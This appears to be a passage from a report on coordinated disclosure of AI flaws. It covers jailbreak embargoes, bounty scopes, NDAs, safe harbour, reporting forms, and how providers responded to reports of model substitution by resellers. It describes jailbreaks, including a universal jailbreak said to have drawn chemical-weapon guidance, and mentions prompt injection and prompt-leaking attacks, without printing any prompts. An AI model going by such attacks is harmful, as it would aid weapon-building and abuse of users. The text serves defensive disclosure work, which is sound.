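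Project Zero's argument for publishing flaws that are still unfixed when the deadline passes does not apply well to jailbreaks. The team argues that publishing such a flaw seldom helps attackers much, because its reports typically cover one part of an exploit chain, and the attacker still has to build the rest. An attacker may be able to use a published jailbreak just by copying and pasting it. If the deadline passes without a fix, the auditor can publish the type of weakness, the affected models and the success rate, but withhold the working prompt.

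All four attack methods that Zhang and colleagues used came from earlier papers, so an embargo on the methods would have protected very little. The team still withheld its prompts and the harmful answers.

People downstream can get some warning before the deadline. Under a trial that Willis (2025) announced, Project Zero states publicly within about a week that it has reported a flaw. It gives the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Companies that build on the product then know to watch for a fix.

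An auditor could give researchers a similar but less detailed warning. Announcing that "Service H's GPT-4o-mini is under report" would reveal almost the whole finding before the service had replied. The auditor could instead announce, without naming a service, that some unofficial endpoints for GPT-4o-mini have failed identity tests, so that researchers could pause their work.

### Telling several providers at once

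Suppose an auditor finds a new jailbreak that works on models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. If she tells only OpenAI and later publishes, attackers learn of a weakness that the other two companies have had no chance to fix. She should report it to all three on the same day, give them the same publication date, and tell each company who else has received the report. If one company needs an extension, all three should get it.

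Before writing to the companies, an auditor has to reproduce the jailbreak on each company's official endpoint. A result from a reseller may belong to a different model, or may understate a weakness, as the audit's jailbreak scores for Gemini-2.5-flash did. If she wants to join a provider's bounty programme, she should also check that its confidentiality terms let her tell the others.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organisation that would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies simultaneously, under a limited embargo. CERT/CC already does this for software, and FLARE-AI, the reporting tool from Longpre and colleagues, can send it AI reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe FLARE-AI as early-stage and dependent on developers' willingness to engage. A coordinator is useful to an auditor who lacks contacts or has many companies to notify, but if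 there are only three, she can also write to each directly.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an information-sharing agreement among its members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to share jailbreak data under it and to publish how much they use it. DeepSeek is not among the members they name.

Anthropic had earlier proposed something similar. *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, an undated statement, describes a process for developers to disclose significant risks and the corresponding mitigations to one another, and mentions a pilot with other laboratories. Both arrangements could spread a warning more widely than an auditor can, especially if they include details of a fix. But they connect developers with one another, and an outside reporter has no assurance that her finding will be passed on through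 them, so she should not count a report to one member as notice to the rest.

### When to involve a regulator

Selling Qwen2.5-7B as GPT-4o-mini would mislead customers whatever the operator intended, so a consumer protection agency is the natural place to report a substitution finding. The United States Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a crackdown on deceptive AI claims in 2024, and Zhang and colleagues compare their use of "deceptive" with such regulatory concerns. The FTC would have difficulty pursuing an anonymous operator abroad. The European Union's AI Office oversees developers of general-purpose models, so it is better suited to reports of a serious weakness in a provider's own model than to reports of a reseller's false label.

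When to tell the authorities depends on the danger. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would tell governments and developers about a jailbreak at the same time. A substitution complaint can wait until the service has had a chance to explain, because a mistaken complaint could start an investigation of an honest business. The auditor should also consider that many of the affected authors work in China, where a complaint to the authorities could draw attention to researchers as well as to the reseller.

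### A timeline for one finding

Take GPT-4o-mini at service H, which resembled Qwen2.5-7B, and suppose that the auditor has just finished testing it. A 30-day plan could run as follows:

- Day 0: The auditor completes the evidence file and deposits its hash. A colleague who took no part in the tests reruns the analysis.
- Day 1: She reports to OpenAI, names day 31 as the publication date, and asks the company to search its logs for her requests and save the relevant records before it closes any account. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, has nothing to fix and doesn't need a report.
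- Day 8: She invites service H to comment by day 22. On the same day she alerts the authors whose public code calls the service.
- Day 22: The comment period ends. She corrects any errors, runs the tests that the replies call for, and decides whether a complaint to a regulator is justified.
- Day 31: She publishes the finding with the service's reply, or states that it sent none.

The week between the letters to OpenAI and to service H gives OpenAI time to save its records before the reseller can change accounts. If OpenAI finds the test requests in its logs, the auditor has to withdraw any suggestion that another model answered them and look for another cause of the measured difference. If service H shows that it paid a supplier for GPT-4o-mini, the difference is still valid, but the supplier may have caused it, so the auditor should give the supplier a chance to comment too. That would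 justify one extension of perhaps 14 days, on the same terms for everyone.

Service H might also switch to the genuine model on day 9. The auditor should then report the improvement and publish the earlier measurements on schedule, because the researchers' old results came from whatever the service was running before the switch.

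## Reporting to a model provider

Many AI companies give auditors no way to report findings. For *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies and found no reporting channel at 96 of them (36%).

Piao and colleagues drew 264 companies from the product lists that Gartner, a market research firm, keeps in nine AI categories. For each company, they looked for a security.txt file, which lists a website's security contact, and then searched the platforms that host bounty programmes, the wider web and the company's own site. They found that 40% of the companies pay for valid reports, 16% accept reports without paying, and 8% give only a contact address. They may have missed a few reporting channels, but an auditor would probably miss the same ones.

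Model providers do better than the other companies. Only 8% of them have no reporting channel, compared with 68% of companies that sell data science and machine-learning platforms. Among model providers, 48% mention AI flaws in their policies, compared with 18% of all the companies. A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover it. Cursor, a coding tool, has such a policy but has fixed a prompt injection, a flaw in which a model follows instructions hidden in the text it reads.

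### What the policies accept

For the 48 companies that mention AI, Piao and colleagues counted how often a policy accepts or excludes each type of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
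| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The paper's introduction gives 17% for hallucination, but one policy in seven is 14%. The counts are so small that if one more of the eleven policies accepted jailbreaks, the share that do would rise from 27% to 36%.

Policies are broadest when they define a flaw by its effect. All nine that mention unauthorised access to data accept reports of it, whatever technique the attacker used. An auditor who finds such an effect should therefore open the report with it. "One customer can read another's messages" is more likely to fall within scope than "the model can be jailbroken", even if both describe the same test.

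Companies most often exclude a flaw because it has no demonstrable security impact (eight companies) or because the model is behaving as expected (seven). Five mention results that nobody can reproduce consistently. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that staff who can't reproduce a report don't know whether they have made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the result appears once in a hundred tries.

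An auditor can help the provider reproduce a fault by stating how often it appears, so that the provider doesn't stop testing too soon. If a fault appears in 1% of attempts, someone who tries 100 times still has a 37% chance of never seeing it, and needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Channels for jailbreaks in 2026

OpenAI (2026) opened a public safety bounty in March, alongside its older bounty for security flaws. The safety bounty covers agents that attackers can hijack, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways around its account controls. A hijack must work at least half the time to qualify. Jailbreaks are out of scope, but OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns for particular harms, such as biological risks, which researchers can apply to join.

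Anthropic also runs a bounty for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but researchers must be accepted into it. Its newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 has much looser rules. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit, and researchers may tell other affected companies and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The newer programme does not pay for submissions.

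At other companies the choice is narrower, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it:

| Company | Route for a jailbreak | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private campaigns on particular harms | Application and a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, weapons | Bounty programme | Application and a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, cyber | Open programme for Fable 5 | No non-disclosure agreement, agreed publication date, no payment |
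| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form inside its products | No promise of action |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | A safety email address outside its bounty | No published process |
| Meta | None in its bounty programme | The bounty excludes jailbreaks |

Google and Meta have had these limits for some time. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) recorded that Meta restricted its bounty to privacy and security issues, and that Google's accepted several kinds of attack on models but not jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues still class both companies among the nine "active supporters" of AI reports. They give credit for clear rules, including rules that exclude some kinds of report.

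### Whether jailbreaks belong in a bounty programme

Google excludes jailbreaks partly because it regards them as a different kind of problem. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a security hole, which needs a fix, from an abuse risk, which often comes with a useful feature and needs protections against exploitation at scale. Piao and colleagues quote a similar argument from OpenAI, that problems with a model's behaviour "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly."

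Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. If so, a report is useful even when the underlying weakness remains, because it supplies those examples, which long-term work also needs. Google's feedback buttons can't easily supply them, because they let a user flag a bad answer but not explain the method that produced it.

Google's argument is stronger against paying for every jailbreak than against accepting reports. A bounty for each new wording could bring in thousands of near-duplicates. Security researchers consulted by Longpre and colleagues expected this problem. A company could instead accept all serious reports, group similar ones and pay only for those that reveal a new weakness.

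### Where to send a report about a reseller

Piao and colleagues count 17 named types of AI flaw, and none of them is a third-party seller giving a false model name, though a company might stretch its category for supply-chain flaws to include this. OpenAI's safety bounty doesn't mention resellers either. Its closest category is account and platform integrity, which includes ways to evade bans and to manipulate the signals OpenAI uses to decide which accounts to trust. A reseller may well be doing both, but an auditor who has only bought a key and read the answers can't show how the reseller does it.

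Under the same bounty, OpenAI considers other reports case by case if the flaw directly harms users and discrete steps would fix it. An auditor could argue that a report on GPT-4o-mini at service H qualifies, since customers get worse answers than they paid for and OpenAI could close the accounts behind the service. That argument fails if the requests never reached OpenAI.

OpenAI's safety and security teams pass reports between their two bounty programmes, so a report sent to the wrong one may still reach the right team. The people who enforce regional limits may be on a different team from either. The reporter should therefore state in the first line that the report concerns a third-party seller, and ask the recipient to forward it to whoever handles unauthorised resale.

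A customer who reaches Gemini through a reseller never sees Google's feedback buttons, so the auditor can write to Google's security contact instead. For DeepSeek, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't discuss, she could start with any security.txt file on its website and the contact address in its terms of service.

An ordinary contact address with no conditions attached is generally better than a bounty program for reporting a substitution finding. The finding is unlikely to earn a reward, and the person reporting it needs to stay free to tell the service and the researchers who used it.

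### What a usable report contains

Longpre and colleagues surveyed reporting systems whose forms range from seven fields (OpenAI's security bounty) to 53 (MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems). Reporters wanted short forms, while recipients wanted enough detail to act on. FLARE-AI is a compromise, with six required fields and up to 30 in total.

The form opens with three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the reporter answers yes to the last, the form stops and directs them to the proper authorities, because even possessing or submitting the evidence may be a crime.

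The second question is hard to answer for a substituted endpoint, because the only possible bad actor is the reseller or its supplier. If the auditor answers yes, the form can include questions about the attacker's resources and objectives, which she doesn't know. She can avoid making an accusation that the evidence can't support by answering no and explaining the difficulty in the description.

The core fields identify the reporter and the system, classify the flaw, describe it, give its impact and record the time. Most of the rest help the recipient check the finding. A report to OpenAI about GPT-4o-mini at service H could read as follows, with longer material in an attached file:

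| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reporter | Name, institution and an email address that someone will keep checking |
| System | Service H's endpoint, sold as GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI's own endpoint was the comparison and passed the identity test |
| Access route | A key bought from a third-party reseller. The reseller's supplier is unknown |
| Time | September to December 2025, with the time of each request in the attached file |
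| Type of flaw | Other: the endpoint does not behave like the model named |
| Description | The endpoint failed equality tests against OpenAI's endpoint on mathematics and science questions, scored far lower in mathematics, and resembled Qwen2.5-7B more than any other model in the database. The cause is unknown |
| Impact | Customers pay 9% more than OpenAI charges and get worse answers in mathematics. Researchers may publish results under the wrong model's name |
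| Steps to reproduce | Prompts, settings, sample sizes, test results and code in the attached file. The service may have changed since |
| Action requested | Search the logs for the attached requests, save the records before closing any account, and confirm whether OpenAI answered them |
| Disclosure | No other party has this report yet. Service H will have a chance to comment, and publication will follow on the date given in the covering letter |

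The description of the system and access route needs the most care. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, its location and how the reporter accessed it, but most forms have a field only for the model's name. If the auditor enters only "GPT-4o-mini", OpenAI's staff will probably test their own endpoint, find nothing wrong and close the report.

This field is easy to get wrong. FLARE-AI's published example report lists GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system, but the attack it describes recovered parts of two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. Software that forwards reports by model name would not catch the mismatch, although a human reader would.

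The form has a field for session identifiers, which the provider can use to search its logs. These work well when a reporter has used the provider's own product, but they may be lost when requests go through a reseller, and the provider will then have to search for the text of the requests. The auditor can plan ahead by sending a few extra requests that each contain a unique, harmless phrase. OpenAI could then search for the phrase even if the reseller had added its own instructions around it. These requests should stay out of the benchmark, since the phrase could affect the answers.

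Recipients also want to know whether the auditor has published the finding or soon will, because this affects how urgently they treat it. Of the forms in the survey, only Google's and CERT/CC's include this question. On any other form, the auditor can put the publication date in the description.

A jailbreak found during the same audit should go in a separate report. Whoever receives that report needs the working prompt and enough of the output to judge the harm, and neither belongs in a complaint about a reseller. The two reports may also go to different teams under different confidentiality terms.

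### How providers judge severity

A provider usually ranks reports before deciding which to investigate. Piao and colleagues found that four of the nine most supportive companies publish severity ratings specific to AI. Microsoft has a table for common flaws in machine-learning systems, and Google assesses impact and probability separately.

OpenAI and Anthropic grade submissions of weapons-related jailbreaks against criteria that researchers can't see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that a flaw one developer puts in its top category may hardly interest another, and that a company has a reason to understate how serious its own failures are. They want each company to publish its criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. As a first step, Anthropic has developed a severity framework for cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

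An auditor reporting a substituted endpoint has to supply her own severity scale, because a cyber jailbreak framework doesn't help rank this kind of fault. She can state, for example, how far accuracy fell, on what kind of question, and how many published papers appear to rely on the service. Longpre and colleagues ask for separate ratings of harm to individuals and to society, which suits this case because a wrong mathematics answer may do one customer very little harm, while the same fault across dozens of papers could mislead a whole field.

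### Sending one report to several organisations

Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced FLARE-AI's public release on 1 July in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. A reporter fills in one form, and the tool turns it into a file that people and software can read. It then suggests which developers, coordinators and incident databases should receive the report, based on the model and the type of flaw. The reporter chooses among these recipients, or downloads the file and sends it herself. The tool doesn't store the report by default.

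At launch, delivery worked for only a few organisations, so an auditor should use the suggested recipients as a list of whom to contact and confirm that each one received the report.

The auditor should also check the recipients that FLARE-AI preselects, which can include incident databases whose purpose is to make failures public. Longpre and colleagues plan to give databases only the public part of a report, but even the names of the service and the model would reveal a substitution finding. She should therefore deselect the databases until publication. She should also leave Qwen2.5-7B out of the list of affected systems, because including it may add Alibaba to the suggested recipients.

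Longpre and colleagues list flaws that spread through API dependencies as a topic for future work. The form can record that access came through a reseller, but an auditor can't yet rely on it to work out whom to notify in a chain of resellers.

### The dispute over non-disclosure agreements

The bounties that accept weapons-related jailbreaks require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program without express ...". OpenAI's NDA covers all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

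Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that such terms, unlike an ordinary embargo, have no end date. Under these NDAs, a researcher who has reported a jailbreak to one company may be unable to report it to a government, or to another company whose models it also works on.

The argument for secrecy is that a working jailbreak could help someone build a weapon before the company has blocked it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this. They would keep the prompts and harmful outputs confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the company has fixed the flaw or a set period has passed. They would also allow reports to governments and to other companies whose models have the same flaw.

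The ban on discussing resolved jailbreaks is the hardest part to defend. A prompt that one company has blocked may still work on a competitor's model, which is a good reason to keep the prompt out of public view, but also a reason to let the researcher warn the competitor. That risk doesn't justify hiding that the jailbreak existed.

It is less clear how much harm the NDAs have done. Barton-Cooper and Gleave rely on the published terms and their own experience, and don't count the findings that failed to reach another company. Both work on finding jailbreaks, so they would benefit from looser terms. Anthropic's cyber programme is better evidence that a company can accept dangerous findings without an NDA, although it is too new to show how well this works.

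They attribute the difference between Anthropic's two programmes to outside pressure, because the company set up the cyber channel after the United States government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5. The type of harm may also matter, because software makers can patch a security flaw that an attacker has learned about, but nobody can withdraw instructions for a weapon once they are public.

If an auditor submits a jailbreak and a substitution finding together under an NDA that covers all "findings, and communications", the NDA might extend to the substitution finding, and she could then be unable to warn researchers about the service. She can avoid this by reporting the substitution first, through a channel without an NDA. Before submitting the jailbreak, she should ask in writing whether she may report it to other companies, and look for another channel if the answer is no.

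### What safe harbour covers

Testing a model for harmful output generally breaks its provider's usage policy. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argue that companies discourage independent safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. A safe harbour clause is meant to remove that threat. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mention AI and in 18% of those that don't. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that such a clause may not clearly protect research on jailbreaks if the programme excludes them.

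HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bounty programmes for other organisations, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research in January. An organisation that adopts it promises to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to take legal action, and to grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service. The organisation also promises to support the researcher if a third party makes a claim over authorised research. The announcement includes no promise that the researcher will keep her account.

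According to HackerOne's help page, a programme has to switch on the AI safe harbour, whereas the one for ordinary security research is on by default for new programmes. Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but that alone doesn't show that it has adopted the AI version. An auditor should look for the safe harbour badge on the programme's page and also read the scope, because adopting the safe harbour doesn't expand the list of systems that researchers may test.

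HackerOne sets useful standards for how companies should apply the promise. A company shouldn't decide alone whether research was in good faith, and it shouldn't withdraw protection after a disagreement. The protection should also cover research done before the researcher submitted a report or accepted any terms.

The safe harbour's main gap for an audit of resellers is that it covers only AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. If OpenAI adopted it and an auditor then bought GPT-4o-mini from service H, OpenAI could not waive service H's terms or promise that service H wouldn't sue. OpenAI also could not make commitments on Google's behalf if the auditor bought Gemini there too.

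Even OpenAI's promise might not apply. If service H forwarded the requests to OpenAI, the auditor was testing a system that OpenAI owns, but through an unauthorised route. If the service answered with Qwen2.5-7B on its own computers, she wasn't testing OpenAI's system at all. She can't know which it is before the test, because the test is meant to find that out.

Government policy gives researchers only partial legal protection. CyberScoop reports that four years before HackerOne's announcement, the United States Department of Justice said it would stop seeking criminal charges for good-faith security research under the country's main computer crime law. That policy doesn't prevent private lawsuits or bind prosecutors in Germany, where CISPA is based.

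An auditor can still reduce her exposure by asking OpenAI whether it objects to small test purchases from resellers, without naming one. HackerOne advises researchers to ask about borderline conduct in advance. If OpenAI doesn't object, she should keep the reply. If it objects or doesn't answer, her institution's lawyers should see the plan before she buys anything.

Three of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed accept anonymous reports, including Anthropic's form and CERT/CC's. But the recipient of an anonymous report can't easily ask for more evidence, which matters when the finding is statistical and the service may already have changed.

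### A third-party clearinghouse

The independent clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would accept jailbreak reports all year, check who submitted them, and notify companies. It would grade every report against one set of criteria, with outside specialists judging the dangerous outputs. It would also help companies share defences, pay researchers from a fund that the companies finance, and publish figures on how common and severe jailbreaks are and how long fixes take.

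The greatest gain would probably be in how flaws are graded. A company that grades its own flaws has a stake in the result, and outsiders can't compare two companies that use different criteria.

The clearinghouse would have its own weaknesses. The companies it graded would fund it, so it would need a guarantee that they couldn't cut the funding after an unwelcome grade. Identity checks would deter people who want to report anonymously. A central collection of working jailbreaks would also be valuable to attackers. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge the danger of centralising information about flaws and avoid part of it by not storing reports centrally, but a clearinghouse that grades reports and shares datasets would have to store them centrally.

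The proposal also covers jailbreaks, where the affected parties are model developers. A report about service H would raise the question of whether to notify the reseller, and a body that the developers finance might not be neutral about a business that resells their models without permission.

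## How providers respond and what to do after a partial response

Even a good report sent to the right address may get only a short reply, such as "thank you, we're looking into it." This confirms that the report arrived, but not that anyone repeated the test, accepted the result or changed anything. The auditor should record these steps separately, because a company can complete one and never reach the next.

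| Step | Evidence that it happened | For GPT-4o-mini at service H |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | A person replies | OpenAI confirms that someone has read the report |
| Reproduction | The company repeats the test or finds traces in its records | OpenAI searches its logs and says whether it answered the test requests |
| Agreement on severity | The company gives its own rating and reasons | OpenAI says whether it considers the problem serious enough to act on |
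| Fix | The company describes the change and dates it | OpenAI closes the accounts behind the service, or service H starts to deliver the advertised model |
| Check of the fix | Someone outside the company tests again | The auditor buys a new key and retests the endpoint |
| Notice to those affected | The people who relied on the service receive a warning | Service H tells its customers, and the auditor tells researchers |

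An automatic reply shows only that a mail system accepted the message. A company may fix a flaw without writing back, so silence doesn't prove that the flaw is still there.

### What "partial acknowledgment" leaves out

Zhang and colleagues sent the substitution patterns and the names of the affected models to the developers of all three model families they had audited. They describe the response only as "partial acknowledgment". This could mean that only one or two of the three companies answered, or that all three answered but accepted only some of the findings. Readers can infer only that at least one company received the report.

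A fuller statement would fit in a short paragraph. It would give the date of each report and how many companies replied, searched their logs, accepted the finding, made a change and warned anyone. It would also give the date and result of the latest retest. The results of the log searches would be especially useful, because readers can't get them any other way.

The companies may have asked the group to keep their replies confidential. Even then, the group could often report how many replied, since "two of the three replied" doesn't reveal which two. An auditor can avoid this problem by asking in her first message whether she may publish the company's answer.

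*Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (2026), a study of Android apps that expose data to other developers' apps, has a more informative disclosure statement that is hardly longer. It states that 43 developers had acknowledged the report and 14 had confirmed a fix. Google, which received reports on 102 apps in its store, had sent no substantive response. If the statement had included only the acknowledgements, readers could easily have assumed that all 43 developers had fixed their apps.

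### How often reports lead to repairs

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed count in *Mind your key*. (This is Pinran Gao, not the Gao who developed model equality testing.) They tested 444 iPhone apps that use language models and found that an outsider could reuse the app's model access at the developer's expense in 282 of them. They wrote to the developers of all 282 through the App Store's contact channel and sent the same requests again 90 days later.

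| Result after 90 days | Apps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Server refused the old request | 78 | 28% |
| Old request still worked | 66 | 23% |
| Server unreachable | 83 | 29% |
| Other server error | 46 | 16% |
| Server limited the number of requests | 9 | 3% |

According to the paper's abstract, 72% of the apps remained exploitable. That figure includes every app that didn't refuse the old request, even those whose servers had disappeared. The retest confirmed the flaw in only 23%.

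The 28% that Gao and colleagues count as repaired is probably too high as well. In 51 of those 78 apps, the original request had carried a token, a temporary pass that the app's server issues. Tokens often expire within hours, so a server might refuse one after 90 days whether or not the developer had read the report. The retest did not try collecting a new token from the app, as an attacker would. The other 27 apps, just under 10% of the 282, give better evidence of a change. In 15, someone had cancelled an exposed key, and in 12 the developer had added a login check to a server that used to answer anyone.

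Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) had far fewer companies to notify about the findings in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, and got a much better result. Providers often cache prompts, storing part of the work done on one prompt so they can respond faster to the next one with the same opening. If unrelated customers share a cache, a fast response can reveal that someone else recently sent a similar prompt. Gu and colleagues found caching at eight of 17 providers, seven of which shared caches between unrelated customers.

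Gu and colleagues notified all eight providers in October 2024, gave them 60 days before publication, and know of at least five that made changes. Anthropic had nothing to fix because it shared its cache only within each customer's organisation, as its documentation said. If all five changes were at the other providers, at least five of the seven with the flaw responded. But Gu and colleagues count updated documentation as a change, and that informs customers without ending the sharing between organisations. OpenAI did end the sharing for the affected model.

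Companies were more divided over *Whisper Leak* (2025), in which Microsoft researchers showed that someone watching encrypted chatbot traffic could infer the topic from the size and timing of the data packets. The researchers began notifying companies in June 2025. OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI deployed countermeasures, according to CyberInsider's *Microsoft warns of Whisper Leak side channel on encrypted LLM traffic*, while other companies declined or didn't respond. The companies that declined gave "various rationales", Live Science reports in *Popular AI chatbots have an alarming encryption flaw*.

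Microsoft's announcement, *Whisper Leak* (2025), says the company worked successfully with "multiple vendors" but doesn't give a rate. The paper also thanks Meta for helping to address the findings, but CyberInsider doesn't list Meta among the companies that deployed a countermeasure. An auditor who thanks a company should say separately whether the company made a change.

xAI responded very differently to another report that year. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent its safety address a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of harmful request. As Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it, he included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The Whisper Leak reports had come from Microsoft, whose security response centre helped to manage them. The two cases also differed in the type of flaw,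 so they can't show whether the sender mattered.

Four other studies cover exposed credentials and related flaws. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examines skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an AI agent can load. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) examines keys left in web pages, and *LM-Scout* (2025) examines Android apps that use language models. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) tests whether users can extract an app's hidden instructions.

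| Study | What the researchers reported | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* | Credentials written into the code of skills, and malicious skills | Repairs in 91.6% of the credential cases, removal of 83 malicious skills |
| *Keys on Doormats* | 1,748 working keys to 14 services | Removal of about half within two weeks |
| *LM-Scout* | Weak protection of model access in Android apps | Improvements in 16 apps, while many developers did not reply or thought the flaws insignificant |
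| *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* | Leaks of hidden instructions, to 368 developers and to the platforms that host the apps | Repairs by some developers, acknowledgements but no announced remedy from the platforms |

The rates are not directly comparable because the studies define a repair differently and wait for different periods. Even the 91.6% does not account for credentials that can survive in copies of a skill after its author has removed them from the original. None of these figures predicts how often a report of model substitution leads to a repair. The audit by Zhang and colleagues is the closest case, but it gives no count.

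### Why responses stop short

The difficulty of the repair explains part of the pattern. Among the iPhone apps, 54 had exposed a model provider's key. After 90 days, 15 of those keys had been cancelled, and at most five apps still accepted the old request. Another 92 apps relied on a server that answered requests from anyone. Only 12 of those servers had added a login check, and 31 were still open. Cancelling a key takes minutes, whereas adding a login check means changing both the server and the app. The companies that issued the keys may have cancelled some of them, since cloud companies already disable keys they find in public.

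However, the lack of a complete fix doesn't fully explain inaction. Four companies deployed countermeasures to Whisper Leak, even though no countermeasure removes the risk entirely and one, adding fake packets, can triple the traffic.

Sometimes the recipient doesn't control the faulty part. One developer in *LM-Scout* used Firebase, Google's platform for building apps, and couldn't change how it worked, so they suggested reporting the problem to Firebase. They still planned extra protections and offered the researchers a permanent membership in thanks.

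A platform can also act on mistakes in other people's software. *Don't Leak Your Keys* (2023) describes secret keys exposed by mini-programs, small apps that run inside WeChat. After the report, developers of the affected mini-programs received a warning, and WeChat released a new function for checking data, based on a defence the researchers had recommended.

OpenAI has less power over service H because it neither runs the service nor knows its customers, which could well explain why a report leads to no fix. But OpenAI can search the logs no matter who runs the service, so the reply "This isn't our service" is incomplete without an answer about the logs.

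Companies may also disagree about how serious a finding is. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper write that the companies listen to them but still dispute severity and decide alone when to update their safeguards. The company is sometimes right. One app in *LM-Scout* seemed to have a failed limit because it allowed more free requests than it advertised, but its developer was experimenting with the number. A dispute is more useful than silence because the auditor can test the company's reasons or publish them beside her own.

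Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may keep companies quiet. They quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that recording a risk "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". They also note that in April 2026 OpenAI testified in support of a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, though it later retreated from that position. This is good evidence that OpenAI cares about liability, but it doesn't show that any company has ignored a report because of it. Ignoring a report gives a company limited protection, since the sender keeps a copy and an automated reply shows that the report arrived. A company might still worry more about a chemical weapons jailbreak than about a leak of chat topics, which would fit xAI's different responses.

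Too many weak or near-duplicate reports could have the same effect. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have needed personal contacts on the right team to get their findings noticed. Staff may be unable to keep up with the public inbox, or the inbox may belong to the wrong team. Companies could settle the question by publishing how many reports they receive and how many prove valid.

When a reseller uses a false label, the most likely reason for a partial response seems to be that the provider has no control over the label. Zhang and colleagues published only two words, which is too little to confirm this.

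### Whether the report caused a later change

By the time Zhang and colleagues finished their paper, four of the 17 resellers had closed. They do not attribute the closures to their disclosure. They had not contacted the resellers and found no evidence of a causal link. The disclosure could have had an indirect effect if a model provider read the report and closed a reseller's accounts. But two of the four had already closed during the measurements, and the paper doesn't say when the providers received the reports, so readers can't tell whether the reports came before the closures.

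Small online services often close for reasons unrelated to a disclosure. Gao and colleagues found 421 apps with possible leaks, and the servers behind 66 of them were already offline before the group notified any developer. Another 83 servers were unreachable 90 days after the reports. Some developers may have shut theirs down in response, as the group suggests, but other servers would probably have gone offline anyway.

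Developers can also fix a reported flaw for reasons other than the report. One developer in *LM-Scout* overlooked the researchers' email for several months and replied only after an attack on the app had cost money. If that developer then fixed the flaw, a simple before-and-after count would attribute the fix to the email, although the attack was probably the stronger reason.

Several resellers outside the sample now display "model verification passed" badges, and new websites offer to test services for substitution. Zhang and colleagues also don't attribute these changes to their disclosure. An auditor shouldn't accept a badge as evidence of a fix, because it doesn't show what the service delivers to an ordinary customer today.

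When a provider fixes the specific problem that was reported, a connection to the report is much more likely than when a reseller goes out of business. OpenAI stopped sharing its embedding model's cache between customers after Gu and colleagues reported the sharing and before they published. It might have planned the change already, so a statement from the company about what prompted it would help.

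Researchers with hundreds of recipients could measure how much their reports increase repairs by sending them in random order. Suppose they notified a random half of 282 developers immediately and the other half 30 days later. If 25% of the first half and 10% of those still waiting had repaired the flaw by day 30, the reports would account for about 15 percentage points of the first half's repair rate. Researchers could use the same method to test whether a well-known sender, a different channel or a reminder makes a difference.

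The delay would leave some users exposed for another month, so this design suits only flaws that do little harm in that time. It also needs many recipients. An auditor who writes to only three model providers can't separate the effect of her report from other causes, so she should publish the dates without claiming credit, even though the report may have had an effect.

### Following up on silence

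The 30-day plan for a substitution finding leaves room for several attempts to reach the model provider. If OpenAI didn't respond to the report on GPT-4o-mini at service H, the auditor could proceed as follows:

- Day 5: She sends a reminder in the same thread. It repeats the publication date and asks one question that OpenAI can answer briefly: did its servers receive the attached requests?
- Day 10: She tries a second official channel, such as the address for abuse or legal notices, or an employee whose role she can verify. She sends a summary and offers the full file once the recipient confirms that it has reached the right team.
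- Day 15: She asks a coordinator such as CERT/CC to help find a contact. It may decline a complaint about a reseller's false label, since that is not an ordinary security flaw, but it is a more natural choice for a jailbreak.
- Day 24: She confirms the publication date and sends OpenAI the paragraph that will describe its response, with five days to correct it.
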